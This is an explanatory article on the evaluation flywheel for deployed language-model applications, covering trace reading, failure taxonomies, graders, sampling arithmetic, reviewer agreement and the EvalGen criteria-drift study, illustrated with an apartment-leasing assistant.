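# The evaluation flywheel for deployed language models

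## What an evaluation flywheel is

An evaluation flywheel is a repeated cycle in which the team behind a deployed language model application, such as a customer-service chatbot, an assistant for a company's own staff or a coding tool, finds failures in use, measures how often they happen, changes the system and tests it again. Typically the team did not train the underlying model but pays for access to one from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The team steers the model by writing a prompt, which is a set of standing instructions sent with every request, and by connecting the model to documents and software tools. The cycle is named after the heavy wheel that keeps an engine turning between strokes. The hope is that each round will take less effort because the team can reuse tests and other checks from earlier rounds.

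### One failure, followed all the way round

OpenAI's *Building resilient prompts using an evaluation flywheel* (2025), a guide for developers, works through data from an assistant that answers questions from people looking for an apartment. In one failure, the assistant suggested a tour at a time that was not available. For example, a renter might ask to visit on a Sunday, and the assistant might propose three o'clock even though the leasing office is closed on Sundays. The system would not crash or show an error message, and the renter would arrive to find the office closed.

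To find out what happened, the team needs the trace, the full record of the interaction: the renter's messages, any text the system retrieved, its calls to other software such as a calendar, and its replies. Someone reads the trace and adds an annotation, a note or label attached to an output, recording that the assistant offered an unavailable time. After a few dozen annotations, the team can sort the failures into types, using a method from qualitative research, and see whether the bad tour time was a one-off or a common failure.

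If they are common, the team writes a grader, an automatic check that scores an output. A grader can be ordinary code, or it can be a second language model with marking instructions. For tour times OpenAI suggests a model that compares the availability in the assistant's reply with a correct value stored beside the test question. (Whether such a grader agrees with a human expert is something the team has to check separately.)

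The team then tries a fix. It might add a line to the prompt telling the assistant to offer only times that the calendar lists as free. It runs the new version on a collection of stored questions, including the Sunday request, and has the grader score the replies. This is an offline test, which uses stored or simulated inputs instead of live users. It can show that the Sunday request now gets a sensible answer, and it can also reveal a regression, where something that used to work gets worse. If the offline scores look good, the team may run an A/B test, a live experiment that assigns users at random to the old or the new version. In this case, it might compare how many booked tours actually take place under each version.

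The Sunday request stays in the collection, so every later version has to get it right too. OpenAI advises developers to add the graders to the automatic checks that run when software changes. It also advises them to keep watching live traffic for new kinds of failure, after which the reading starts again.

Once the team has added a line to the prompt to fix the Sunday request, passing the test for that request shows only that the old fault has not come back. It is little evidence of how the model handles requests that nobody on the team has read. To measure that, the team needs a held-out set of examples, which it keeps aside during development and uses only for the final measurement. OpenAI's guide prescribes one for developers tuning a model grader, but it has no such step for the prompt, which is the part that shapes what renters see.

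### Why unit tests are not enough

Programmers have kept collections of tests for decades. A unit test runs a small piece of code on a fixed input and checks for a fixed answer. The freeCodeCamp tutorial *How to test and improve AI applications with an evaluation flywheel* gives the example of a function that checks a user's age. The function gives access to a 20-year-old but not to a 16-year-old, and the result is the same on every run.

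Gupta and Husain (2025) explain in *AI Evals* that a language model can produce different results from the same prompt, and that small changes of wording can alter them dramatically. One clean run therefore proves little. If the assistant gets tour times wrong in one reply out of five, a single run will miss the fault four times in five, and ten independent runs will all come out clean about 11% of the time. The team wants a failure rate measured over many cases and many runs.

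Correctness is also partly a matter of judgement, because qualities like tone can't be checked the way a tour time can be checked against a calendar. One practitioner interviewed for *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) had shown a chatbot to a young Black woman, who found it patronising. The team had not heard it that way. Another, who works on voice systems for cars, described sessions in which the engineers saw a bug but the user was delighted with the result. Developers may also not know their own requirements at the start. Gupta and Husain mention a team that expects summaries in prose and later realises that users find bulleted lists easier to scan.

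It is also hard to change one part of a prompt without affecting behavior elsewhere, because the model processes the whole prompt at every request. A line about Sunday tours might also make the assistant less likely to state the office's ordinary opening hours. Changes to the parts around the model can have similar effects. Van der Maden and colleagues cite earlier research on machine learning engineering in which improving one component could cause regressions elsewhere. In Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), *Measuring Agents in Production*, some teams kept old models running beside new ones because even upgrades to better models broke workflows built around the old model's behavior.

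Ordinary tests can still catch failures that take no judgement to detect, such as a broken link to a floorplan. Gupta and Husain advise teams to start with these simple checks and to save model graders for failures that persist after the obvious fixes to the prompt. They estimate that a model grader needs more than 100 labelled examples and continuing upkeep.

### Two loops that share a name

The word "flywheel" also refers to a different loop. NVIDIA's *Data Flywheel* page describes a loop that uses data from a system's interactions to refine its AI models. Both loops draw on much the same material, traces and complaints from real use, but a data flywheel turns it into training examples, while an evaluation flywheel turns it into tests. In an evaluation flywheel, the fixes usually go into the prompt or the surrounding software.

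A failure in NVIDIA's internal assistant shows the difference. The assistant has a router, a component that passes each question to one of several specialised parts. The router sent a question about vacation days in Canada to the part that handles public holidays, but the answer was in company policy. A team working only on prompts would have reworded the router's instructions. In *Adaptive Data Flywheel*, Shukla, Knowles and colleagues (2025) describe how they instead fine-tuned a smaller model, training it further on examples of the task, and replaced the router with it.

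The choice of loop affects which conversations a team can use as tests. A conversation used in training is no longer a fair test, because the model may have learned the answer. Prompt writers face a milder form of this problem when they edit against conversations they have already read. Many teams will run both loops. Gupta and Husain include fine-tuning among the repairs in their cycle, and a team that trains on its traces still needs tests to find out whether the training helped.

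### Where the idea came from

*The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) proposed that large computer systems should manage themselves through a control loop. A supervising program monitors a system, analyses the information, plans a change and executes it, with all four steps sharing a store of knowledge. Shukla and colleagues adopted these four steps by name. Kephart and Chess illustrated the idea with an upgrade to an accounting system. Minutes after five new modules are installed, regression tests find faulty output in three of them. The system returns to its old version while a diagnostic program searches the logs for the cause and sends a report to a developer. The evaluation flywheel follows a similar loop, though people do much of the analysis.

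The practice of reading failures one at a time and counting them comes from machine learning. *Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2022) tells engineers to take about 100 images that a cat recogniser got wrong and record the causes in a spreadsheet. In its example, 8% of the errors involve dogs, 43% involve lions, panthers and other great cats, and 61% involve blurry pictures, with some errors having more than one cause. Fixing the dog problem completely would therefore remove at most 8% of the errors, so the engineer would probably do better to work on something else.

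Ng also saw what all this looking does to the measurement. Given 5,000 labelled images, he would examine errors in a random 500 and leave the other 4,500 unread, to be scored only by machine. If the score on the 500 climbs much faster than the score on the rest, the engineer has started to fit the system to the examples he or she has looked at, and needs new ones. (The 4,500 are not quite a held-out set in the strict sense, since Ng lets engineers use them to tune settings.)

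Engineers were turning live failures into tests before ChatGPT existed. In *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an interview study, ten engineers described how they analysed such failures and updated their test data to match. On one team, every failed prediction went into a queue. Three people reviewed it weekly, and analysts then collected more cases of the same kind for the next round of testing.

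Shreya Shankar, one of the researchers on that study, and the machine learning engineer Hamel Husain later taught a version of the cycle for language models. Strick van Linschoten (2025), in *How to think about evals*, wrote up the first session of their course on 20 May 2025, including its loop of "analyse, measure and improve". Gupta and Husain set out the same three steps in June. The idea of a cycle was already circulating. Shankar and Husain (2026), in *Evals for AI Engineers*, reproduce a diagram from Anthropic's 2024 documentation in which developers write test cases, draft a prompt, test it and refine it. OpenAI's guide, published on 6 October 2025, has the same three steps and credits its diagram to Shankar and Husain's course reader. It helped to popularise the name "evaluation flywheel".

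### How teams evaluate in practice

The number of teams that run anything like this is harder to establish. Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people who build agents, which are language model systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Of the 306 survey responses, 86 concerned systems in production or in a pilot. Only 31 respondents in that group answered the question about evaluation methods, which allowed more than one choice. Of those 31, 74% had people check outputs, 52% used model graders and 42% used rule-based checks.

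These percentages are imprecise because they come from only 31 answers. Given sampling error alone, the true figure for human checking could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%, and the gap between model graders and rules is three respondents. Pan and colleagues also warn that the survey probably over-represents their own professional networks.

Fifteen of the 20 teams they interviewed had no set of test tasks with expected answers, and relied instead on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring of the live system. The other five had built their own sets, four of them from existing material such as logs and support tickets. The researchers saw teams in fields as different as human resources and infrastructure follow the same steps: agree on some questions and answers, collect what users actually ask, and have experts extend the set. These steps make up most of an evaluation flywheel, though the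 teams may not call it that. Every team that used model graders also had people review the results.

Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025. Seventeen collected user feedback, and 12 began with "vibe checks", meaning they tried the system informally to see how it felt. Only three actively used model graders, a much smaller share than in the survey of agent builders, though the two samples are too small and too different to show a trend. More troubling, 17 of the 19 had difficulty turning evaluation results into improvements. One pointed out that a score of 4.6 out of ten is very hard to act on if you don't know the cause, which might be the prompt, the model, the retrieval settings or some combination. Another had asked colleagues what they would do if the product scored 0.5 on "groundedness", which measures whether its answers rest on the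 retrieved documents, and the best reply was that they would monitor for trends.

The strongest practical argument for reading traces before building graders is that a description like "offered a time that wasn't available" gives an engineer somewhere to start looking, which a score of 4.6 does not. But neither study measured whether the teams' evaluation work made their systems more reliable. The fieldwork ended in November 2025, so both studies describe practice from at least a year ago.

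A rising test score cannot fill that gap by itself. The score may rise because the assistant has improved, but also because the team wrote the prompt around its own tests or because the grader passes bad replies. It can also stay high while renters move on to questions that nobody has added to the tests. Evidence from live use is slow and patchy. One engineer interviewed for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) waited at least two weeks for feedback on live predictions and sometimes never got any. An A/B test comes closer to filling the gap, but only for outcomes that somebody records, and the renter at the locked door may just rent elsewhere. Each team that reports success with such a cycle should therefore be asked whether its system became more reliable for its users or only scored better on the team's own tests.

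## Sorting and counting the failures of an apartment leasing assistant

The leasing assistant in OpenAI's guide is almost certainly a product of Nurture Boss, a company that builds AI assistants for the apartment industry. OpenAI does not name the company, but it credits its diagram of the cycle to Shankar and Husain, who often use Nurture Boss as a teaching example. In *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products*, Husain (2025) described working with the company's founder, Jacob, on an assistant that handled voice, text and chat and had trouble rescheduling tours. OpenAI's assistant has the same three channels and the same problem. Nurture Boss also tells customers that it uses evaluations to tune its assistant. The match is useful because Husain gives counts and a before-and-after result for the real product, while the percentages in OpenAI's guide are only illustrations.

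Both accounts describe failure analysis, which means reading traces to find out how a system fails, then grouping and counting the failures. In *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, Husain and Shankar (2025) call it the most important activity in evaluation. In a longer guide, *AI Evals: Everything You Need to Know* (2026), they report that failure analysis and evaluation took 60 to 80% of development time on their own projects.

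### Choosing which conversations to read

A busy assistant may hold thousands of conversations a month, and a team might read a hundred of them. OpenAI advises starting with around 50 traces already known to fail. Husain and Shankar start with a representative set, which includes conversations that went well.

OpenAI's approach saves time, since every trace yields a note. But something must have already marked those traces as failures, usually a complaint or an automatic check, and some failures are much easier to notice than others. Suppose that in one month the assistant offers 100 unavailable tour times and sends 50 broken floorplan links. Half the renters who get a broken link report it, because they notice at once, but only one in ten of those offered a bad tour time do. The team then has 25 complaints about links and 10 about tours, and it will probably fix the links first, though bad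 tour times are twice as common.

A team that reads only failures also has no successes to compare them with. If most failed conversations are long, length might look like the cause even if the successful ones are just as long. The team can't work out how often the assistant fails, either. When it later builds a grader, it will need acceptable replies to check that the grader passes them.

Husain and Shankar list several ways to pick traces. A random sample gives every conversation the same chance but can miss rare problems. A team can also have software cluster similar conversations and take a few from each cluster, or look at extreme cases, such as conversations with unusually many tool calls. More targeted still are traces that a classifier flags or that users rated badly. These are efficient, but a classifier favors the problems it already detects. Husain and Shankar advise exploring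 broadly at the start, and keeping some random traces in every later batch. (A team with no users yet can begin with synthetic queries.)

### Writing the notes

Open coding means writing notes on what went wrong in each trace, without fixed categories. The newsletter Product Growth describes a Nurture Boss trace in which a renter asked for a one-bedroom apartment with the bathroom "not connected". The assistant called its availability tool and returned apartments with connected bathrooms, and a reader would write down roughly that mistake.

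The notes in OpenAI's guide are similarly plain. Two of them are "bot suggested a tour time that wasn't available" and "failed to cancel the original appointment when rescheduling". The other two describe a broken floorplan link and an amenities list that arrived as a single block of text. Someone else could open the trace and find each of these faults, which would be harder with a note like "bad scheduling".

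Husain and Shankar advise against writing a detailed marking scheme first, because reviewers checking each item overlook problems that are not on the list. Reviewers also tend to change their standards as they go. Husain and Shankar advise them to leave causes for later and to record even faults that have nothing to do with the model. The broken floorplan link may come from an old web address in the property's database, but the renter still can't see the floorplan.

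Husain and Shankar suggest that beginners note only the first failure in each trace, since an early mistake often causes the later ones. ChatPRD's account of a demonstration by Husain includes a Nurture Boss conversation that opened with the question "What's up to four month rent?" The assistant took this as a question about rent specials when it should have asked what the renter meant, and the misunderstanding shaped the rest of the exchange. A reader who noted every odd reply would have counted that mistake several times.

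But the shortcut distorts the counts. A failed cancellation can happen only after a renter has booked a tour and asked to move it, so it tends to come late in a conversation. If the assistant has already got something else wrong, the reader stops there and doesn't record the failed cancellation. Husain and Shankar allow readers to tag every independent failure where feasible, which seems worth the extra time when the team will use the counts to decide what to fix.

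Jacob's team built a simple viewer for writing its notes. It showed each conversation beside a space for comments and could filter by channel or property. Husain estimates that teams with well-designed viewers iterate ten times faster, though he gives no measurements. A viewer can still help by showing the calendar, which a reviewer needs to tell whether a tour time was available.

### From notes to failure types

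Axial coding means grouping the notes into named failure types. OpenAI puts the unavailable tour time and the failed cancellation under "tour scheduling/rescheduling issue", and the block of text and the broken link under "formatting error with output". The result is a failure taxonomy, a list of the ways this assistant fails.

At Nurture Boss, the notes were in a spreadsheet with one conversation per row. Husain and the team had a language model propose failure types from the notes, matched each row to a type, and counted the failures of each type with a pivot table. Three types made up more than 60% of the problems: awkward or forgetful conversation, failure to hand renters over to a human, and trouble with rescheduling. Fixing the problems they found took several weeks.

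OpenAI describes its failure types as "predefined", which fits poorly with its advice to begin without a taxonomy. Husain argues for deriving the types from the notes. A team that starts from standard labels such as "hallucination" or "toxicity" may never create a label for rescheduling failures.

An experiment by Atla, a company that builds evaluation tools, gives some support for writing notes before choosing categories. For *What works (and what doesn't) when automating error analysis* (2025), expert annotators reviewed about 50 failed traces, some 700 steps in all, from Tau-Bench, a benchmark for agents. Atla measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The annotators agreed strongly on which steps contained errors (0.865), but very little when they had to assign each error a type from a fixed list (0.094).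 When they wrote free comments and Atla sorted those into types afterwards, agreement on the types was 0.759. This was one company's experiment on one benchmark, and a better list might have produced more agreement. Still, the gap is very large, which suggests that much of the disagreement came from the list and not from the annotators' understanding of the errors.

The grouping can also go wrong. *What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs* (2025), an answer on Husain's site, gives the example of a model that groups "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" as login issues, although they need different fixes. OpenAI's own types have the same weakness. An instruction in the prompt might fix the block of text, but it won't fix a dead link. The two scheduling faults also differ, since one involves reading the calendar and the other involves changing it.

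This matters later in the guide, where OpenAI builds one grader for formatting and one for availability, because neither would catch a failed cancellation. A team could reach a 100% availability score and believe it had fixed tour scheduling, while renters who rescheduled their tours still had two appointments. A sensible test of a failure type is therefore whether a single grader could detect every failure in it.

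### What the counts mean

OpenAI writes that a team "might discover" that 35% of failures involve tour scheduling and 10% involve formatting. These figures are hypothetical, and they are shares of failures rather than failure rates.

Suppose the assistant fails in 100 out of 1,000 conversations, with one failure in each. If 35% of the failures involve scheduling, then scheduling goes wrong in 3.5% of all conversations. If the assistant instead fails in 600 of the 1,000, the same share means scheduling goes wrong in 21% of all conversations. A team that has read only failed traces can't tell which of these rates applies to its assistant.

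A category's share of failures can also change when the number of failures in it hasn't. If the team fixes every scheduling failure in the first example, 65 failures remain, and the 10 formatting failures go from 10% of the total to about 15%, even though the assistant formats its replies as well as before. To see whether a fix worked, the team should divide the number of failures it targeted by the total number of conversations, or by the number of conversations in which that failure could have occurred.

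Husain reports that Nurture Boss's assistant failed 66% of the time at handling dates, as in requests for a tour "two weeks from now". That is the rate among conversations where a date came up. The rate among all conversations could be much lower, because many renters ask only about parking or pets.

How often a failure occurs doesn't measure how much it matters. A renter can still read a badly formatted list of amenities, but one who travels to a closed office wastes an afternoon. Husain and Shankar suggest separating failures that should block a release from those a team can tolerate. For the leasing assistant, a rare double booking would probably take priority over a common formatting fault.

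### How many traces are enough

Reading more traces makes a team less likely to miss a rare failure entirely. Suppose a failure occurs in 2% of conversations and the team reads a random sample of traces. The chance that any one trace is free of the failure is 0.98, so the chance that 50 traces are all free of it is 0.98^50, or about 36%. With 100 traces, the chance is still about 13%.

| Random traces read | Chance of missing a failure found in 1% of conversations | Found in 2% | Found in 5% |
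|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 74% | 55% | 21% |
| 50 | 61% | 36% | 8% |
| 100 | 37% | 13% | 0.6% |
| 150 | 22% | 5% | under 0.1% |

At 10,000 conversations a month, a 2% failure would affect 200 of them. A sample of 100 random traces has about a 40% chance of containing that failure at most once. Seeing it once may not be enough to identify it, because a single odd note rarely becomes a failure type.

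Husain and Shankar advise readers to keep reviewing traces until new ones stop revealing new failure types or changing the existing ones, a point qualitative researchers call theoretical saturation. They combine this rule with a working pool of roughly 100 varied traces. The rule is reasonable for common failures, but a run of traces with nothing new is weak evidence about rare ones. A failure that occurs in 2% of traces has a 67% chance of not appearing in 20 random traces, so a reader who stops after 20 in a row with nothing new may miss it.

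Repeating the review helps more than lengthening the first session. Husain and Shankar recommend reading at least 100 fresh traces in each review cycle, typically every two to four weeks. If the traces are chosen at random, the chance of missing a failure that occurs in 2% of traces falls below 2% after two cycles. They also recommend targeted searches for rare failures, using signals such as retries or a particular sequence of tool calls. To find more cases of the failed cancellation, a team could pull every conversation in which the assistant made a second booking for the same renter. This search will find many more examples than a random sample, but the team can't use the failure rate in the results as the rate for all conversations.

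### Who decides what counts as a failure

Husain and Shankar recommend that most small and medium-sized companies let one expert, whom they call a "benevolent dictator", make the final decisions on quality. For a leasing assistant, this might be an experienced leasing manager. On Lenny's Podcast (2025), Husain said that teams get bogged down when a committee writes the notes, and that the process mustn't become so burdensome that nobody does it. He would pick someone who knows the field and whose taste the team trusts, often the product manager.

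Nurture Boss seems to have started with several annotators instead of the single expert Husain recommends. In his announcement of *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products*, Husain wrote that Jacob's developers divided the conversations among themselves and quickly annotated dozens of them. So his best-known example doesn't test that advice.

The objection to that advice is that an expert can judge consistently and still miss what bothers users. In interviews by van der Maden and colleagues, a young Black woman described a chatbot as patronising, though it had sounded fine to the team that built it. If a member of that team had been the only judge, their notes would not have mentioned the problem. A grader built to match those notes would pass the same replies, and its close agreement with the expert would look like proof of quality.

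Husain partly concedes the point. In the *Field Guide*, he praises teams that reconcile their stakeholders' differing criteria instead of imposing a single standard. He and Shankar also accept that a company working across several cultures may need several annotators, who should label the same traces independently before discussing them.

The team then has to measure how often reviewers agree, but a raw percentage can mislead. If two reviewers each pass 90% of traces at random, they will agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the reviewers agree on 91% of traces, kappa is only (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.5.

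How much this matters depends on the failure. One careful reader is enough for questions of fact, such as whether the office was open on Sunday or whether the old appointment is still in the calendar. Atla's annotators agreed well about where errors were, but their benchmark tasks had a defined right outcome. Judging awkward conversation, one of the three biggest problems at Nurture Boss, depends more on taste. A second reader from outside the team would be most useful there, even one who read only a small sample.

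### The result for date handling

After reading the conversations, the Nurture Boss team sorted the assistant's date-handling errors by type, built specific tests for them and worked on the assistant until it passed more often. Husain reports that the success rate on dates rose from 33% to 95%.

Husain does not say how many conversations each percentage is based on. If the assistant passed 19 of 20 tests, its true success rate on such requests could be anywhere from about 75% to nearly 100%. Even so, luck is unlikely to explain a rise from 33%. A more serious concern is that the team built the tests to catch the failures it was fixing, and Husain mentions no held-out set. The assistant may have learned to handle "two weeks from now" but still fail on "the Friday after Labor Day".

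The figure also covers only how the assistant handles dates. If, hypothetically, a quarter of renters mention a date, cutting date failures from 66% to 5% removes a failure from about 15% of all conversations. That would be a very good result for a few days of reading. But Husain doesn't report whether completed tours or complaints changed, so the evidence supports a large improvement on the team's own tests but doesn't show how much renters benefited.

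### Can a model do the reading?

On Lenny's Podcast, Husain said that giving the traces to a language model to save the expert's time doesn't work, and he called the idea the most common misconception about evaluation. According to *What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs*, a model might file users' repeated complaints of "lag" under general performance issues, which would hide how many people find the product slow. It may also miss a bug that appears only when users paste data from Excel. Under the page's guidelines, a model may propose groupings once a person has read 30 to 50 traces, but people should do the first reading, check the groupings and search for causes.

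These examples are hypothetical, and Husain and Shankar sell a course that teaches the human method. Atla, which sells automation, published measurements of its model, which read traces step by step, flagged errors and commented on them. Human experts agreed with 88.5% of the locations it flagged but only 64.3% of its comments, so it was much better at locating errors than at explaining them.

Atla also tested whether a model could tell which whole traces had failed. The model caught 55% of the failures when given the entire trace at once, and 72% when it also had the step-by-step comments. These are true positive rates in this reference's terms. They are hard to judge because Atla gives no matching true negative rate, and a model that flagged every trace would catch 100% of the failures. The figures also date from October 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, so they don't show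 the limit of what models can do now.

Husain has partly changed his position. *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) describes a method that Shankar demonstrated in June, in which a person and a coding agent work side by side. As the person writes notes in a small review application, the agent updates the list of failure types, checks earlier traces for each new type and picks the next traces to read. Husain and Shankar still want the person to read the first 30 traces without suggestions, because early guesses from the agent can bias the reader. After that, the person accepts or rejects each suggestion.

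The method is weakest when the agent takes over from the reader, because the agent will have no example of many rare failures. A failure that occurs in 2% of traces has a 55% chance of being absent from a random sample of 30. If the agent searches mainly for cases that resemble the reader's notes, it will find more of the failures the reader already knows about. The method reduces this risk by starting with a varied sample and also searching for different failures. Keeping some random traces in the pool would reduce it further and let the team estimate the failure rate without bias.

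*Claude’s new auto eval tool* (Husain, 30 September 2026) comes closest to a current test on this kind of product. Husain tried a new plugin for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on conversations from an apartment leasing assistant. Without any human notes to start from, the plugin found problems with handoffs to humans, formatting and the voice channel. Husain called it the strongest performance he had seen from a tool that looks for issues in one pass, and wrote that other automatic approaches had not found such issues. His blanket statement of 2025 is therefore out of date, at least for discovering failures.

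Husain still advised against using the plugin for now, mainly because it offered a menu of possible failures and recommended building a grader for call transfers before he and his co-reviewer, Isaac Flath, had read any conversations. At that point, they couldn't tell whether call transfers were a common or serious problem. The plugin's author told Husain that changes would follow. The review was a single livestreamed session and includes no count of the failures the plugin missed, so it doesn't show how much human reading a team could skip.

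Other researchers are automating different parts of the work. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn) presents AgentPex, which extracts rules from an agent's prompt and checks traces against them. A tool like this could check every conversation against a rule such as "cancel the old appointment before booking a new one", but it would help less with failures that no written rule covers. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Chatrath and Xue, 2026) addresses the broader problem of finding failure patterns across many traces, including rare but dangerous ones.

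Today it makes sense for a leasing company to have a model search all the traces, since this costs little and may find failures that a sample of 100 would miss. The team should still read some random conversations itself. Otherwise it can't estimate what the model overlooks or tell which of the reported failures matter to renters.

### OpenAI's tools since the 2025 guide

Every step in OpenAI's guide used the company's own platform. Developers uploaded traces to a feature called Datasets, added one column for open coding and another for axial coding, ran graders over the rows and had an automatic tool rewrite the prompt. In *Moving from OpenAI Evals to Promptfoo*, OpenAI (2026) told developers on 3 June that it was winding down Evals, the part of the platform that stores and runs evaluations. OpenAI planned to stop existing users from changing their evaluations on 31 October 2026 and to shut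 Evals down on 30 November.

OpenAI appears to be keeping the annotation part of the workflow. The June guide lists dataset review and prompt iteration among the features that remain, and the shutdown notice suggests Datasets to new users. For running evaluations, OpenAI recommends Promptfoo, an open-source tool that stores the prompts, test cases and graders in a file alongside the application's code.

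Teams have to recreate their evaluations by hand, the only method the migration guide now describes. In *Deprecation notice*, on OpenAI's developer forum, cboisen asked about an export button that the guide had mentioned but the user couldn't find. OpenAI warns that text-similarity scores may differ in the new tool, and it advises developers to validate any rebuilt grader, especially a model grader, before relying on it to catch regressions.

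A leasing team that kept its notes and failure types in a spreadsheet, as Nurture Boss did, could carry them over unchanged. The team would need them because checking a rebuilt grader requires conversations that a person has already labelled.

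## EvalGen and how people's standards change while they grade

A person's labels are a fair check on a grader only if the person applied the same standard to every output. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) gave the first clear account of why people often don't. The researchers watched developers build graders with a tool called EvalGen. The developers needed criteria to mark outputs but worked out those criteria as they marked, a problem the researchers named criteria drift.

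### How EvalGen builds graders

EvalGen is part of ChainForge, an open-source program for testing prompts. The developer starts with a prompt and a batch of outputs. OpenAI's GPT-4 reads the prompt and proposes pass-or-fail criteria in plain English, such as a word limit or a neutral tone. The developer edits the list and chooses whether code or a language model should check each criterion.

GPT-4 then writes several candidate graders for each criterion, and EvalGen runs them on all the outputs. Meanwhile, the developer marks outputs good or bad. EvalGen alternates between showing outputs that the candidates rate as likely bad and outputs that they rate as likely good. When the developer stops, EvalGen keeps the candidate for each criterion that best matches the developer's marks and displays a report card. Developers can also choose to mark at least five outputs before they see any criteria.

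In EvalGen, the developer gives each output a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A thumbs-up is taken to mean that the output meets every criterion, so any candidate assertion that fails that output drops in the ranking. A thumbs-down doesn't record which criterion the output failed. A single grade saves the developer time, but it makes old grades harder to correct when a criterion changes.

### Scoring the match

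The report card uses two rates. Coverage is the share of bad outputs that the graders flag, which is the true positive rate when "positive" means a failure. The false failure rate is the share of good outputs that they wrongly flag. (Shankar and colleagues count a pass as positive, so their names for these rates are the other way round.) Alignment combines the two as a harmonic mean:

alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − false failure rate) ÷ (coverage + 1 − false failure rate)

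Suppose a developer marks 20 outputs and finds 6 bad. A grader catches 4 of the 6 and wrongly flags 2 of the 14 good ones. Coverage is 4 ÷ 6, or 67%, and the false failure rate is 2 ÷ 14, or 14%. Alignment is 2 × 0.667 × 0.857 ÷ (0.667 + 0.857), or 0.75. A grader that flagged every output would have an alignment of zero, because its false failure rate would be 100%.

When EvalGen scores a set of graders together, an output fails if any one of them flags it. Adding a grader can therefore catch more bad outputs but also flag more good ones.

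The 0.75 alignment score is a rough estimate. With only six bad outputs, the true coverage could be anywhere from about 30% to 90%. EvalGen also picks each grader for doing best on these marks and then reports its score on the same marks, so the score will tend to be too high. The team would need a held-out set to correct for that. Alignment also doesn't measure how many flags are right. If only 5% of live outputs are bad, about four out of five flags from a grader with these rates will be wrong.

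### Does a person's choice of criteria help?

EvalGen grew out of *SPADE* (Shankar, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier system that required less of the developer. SPADE derives its criteria from the edits a developer has made to a prompt. In one example, a developer revising a prompt for movie recommendations adds a request for a concise note in the third version, a 100-word limit in the fourth, and a ban on mentioning the user's race in the seventh. Each edit suggests a check. The researchers studied such edits in 19 real applications and found that a few edits could yield more than 50 candidate graders, many of them redundant. SPADE uses labelled outputs to select a small set that still catches most failures. Across nine applications, it needed 14% fewer graders than simpler methods and produced 21% fewer false failures.

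The movie prompt's history also shows a developer's standards becoming more precise over time. But an edit history can only show problems that the developer noticed and tried to fix by changing the prompt.

Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE on two applications. One extracted information from 84 doctor–patient conversations, and the other wrote descriptions of 100 Amazon products. Two of the researchers marked every output. SPADE received all the marks, while EvalGen received 16 per application plus criteria the researchers had chosen.

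| | Medical: EvalGen | Medical: SPADE | Products: EvalGen | Products: SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graders kept | 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Coverage | 33% | 33% | 73% | 49% |
| False failure rate | 10% | 10% | 39% | 39% |
| Alignment | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

EvalGen did as well or better with fewer graders and far fewer marks. But the comparison favours EvalGen, because the same team chose the criteria and supplied the marks that counted as correct. The absolute results are also weak. Both systems missed about 18 of the 27 bad medical outputs, which commonly leaked personal information. EvalGen's graders also wrongly flagged about 20 of the 51 good product descriptions.

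### Nine developers and a hundred tweets

The evidence for criteria drift comes from a separate user study. Shankar and colleagues used a Twitter post to recruit nine practitioners who had experience building language model applications. They asked the participants to build graders for a prompt that told a model to extract up to three well-known people or things from a tweet, describe each in a sentence, and not extract hashtags. Participants had 100 outputs and up to 40 minutes, and they thought aloud as they worked.

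Eight of the nine participants liked the criteria that GPT-4 suggested. They were less sure that the finished graders matched their own marks, giving ratings from 1 to 6 on a scale of 1 to 7, with a median of 4.

Five participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them began by failing any output that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often the model did this, both wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. One of the two also admitted to giving bad marks to outputs that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier marks.

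Participants sometimes used the same wording for different criteria. Everyone wanted "no hashtags", but one participant meant that the model should ignore #Nike entirely, while another was happy for it to extract "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same code, which checked for the # character. The code matched the second participant's grades but not the first's, and grading more outputs would not have fixed the mismatch.

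Drift in five of nine participants shows that it happens and is unlikely to be a rare quirk, but the sample is too small to establish how common it is. The researchers also didn't count how many marks would have changed under the final criteria, which is the number a team would most like to know. Most participants were working on an unfamiliar task with no users of their own to think about, so their standards may have been unusually loose at the start. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would settle the criteria, because participants were adapting them to the outputs they saw. That is plausible, but a 40-minute session is too short to test it.

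### Better standards or lower ones?

Relaxing the proper-noun rule might have been a sensible correction, or people might have been getting used to what the model produces. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues looked at this more directly in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024; final version 2026). They asked five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten people who had used such services to write criteria for a model's answers, first from the prompt alone and then after reading three outputs.

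Some of the later criteria caught real faults. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet after an output recommended it. Other criteria seem to reflect how the outputs happened to look. The dietitians wrote no criteria about visual formatting at first, but averaged 1.4 such criteria each after seeing neatly formatted answers. The maths teachers' average rose from zero to 1.8. The researchers ask whether this is drift or overfitting, in which the criteria fit the few outputs people happened to see. Their data can't distinguish the two because nobody tested the later criteria on new outputs.

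Later standards aren't always better in other settings either. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators judged model answers over three rounds. They kept disagreeing, and they tended to reward dense answers with many references whether or not the references were credible.

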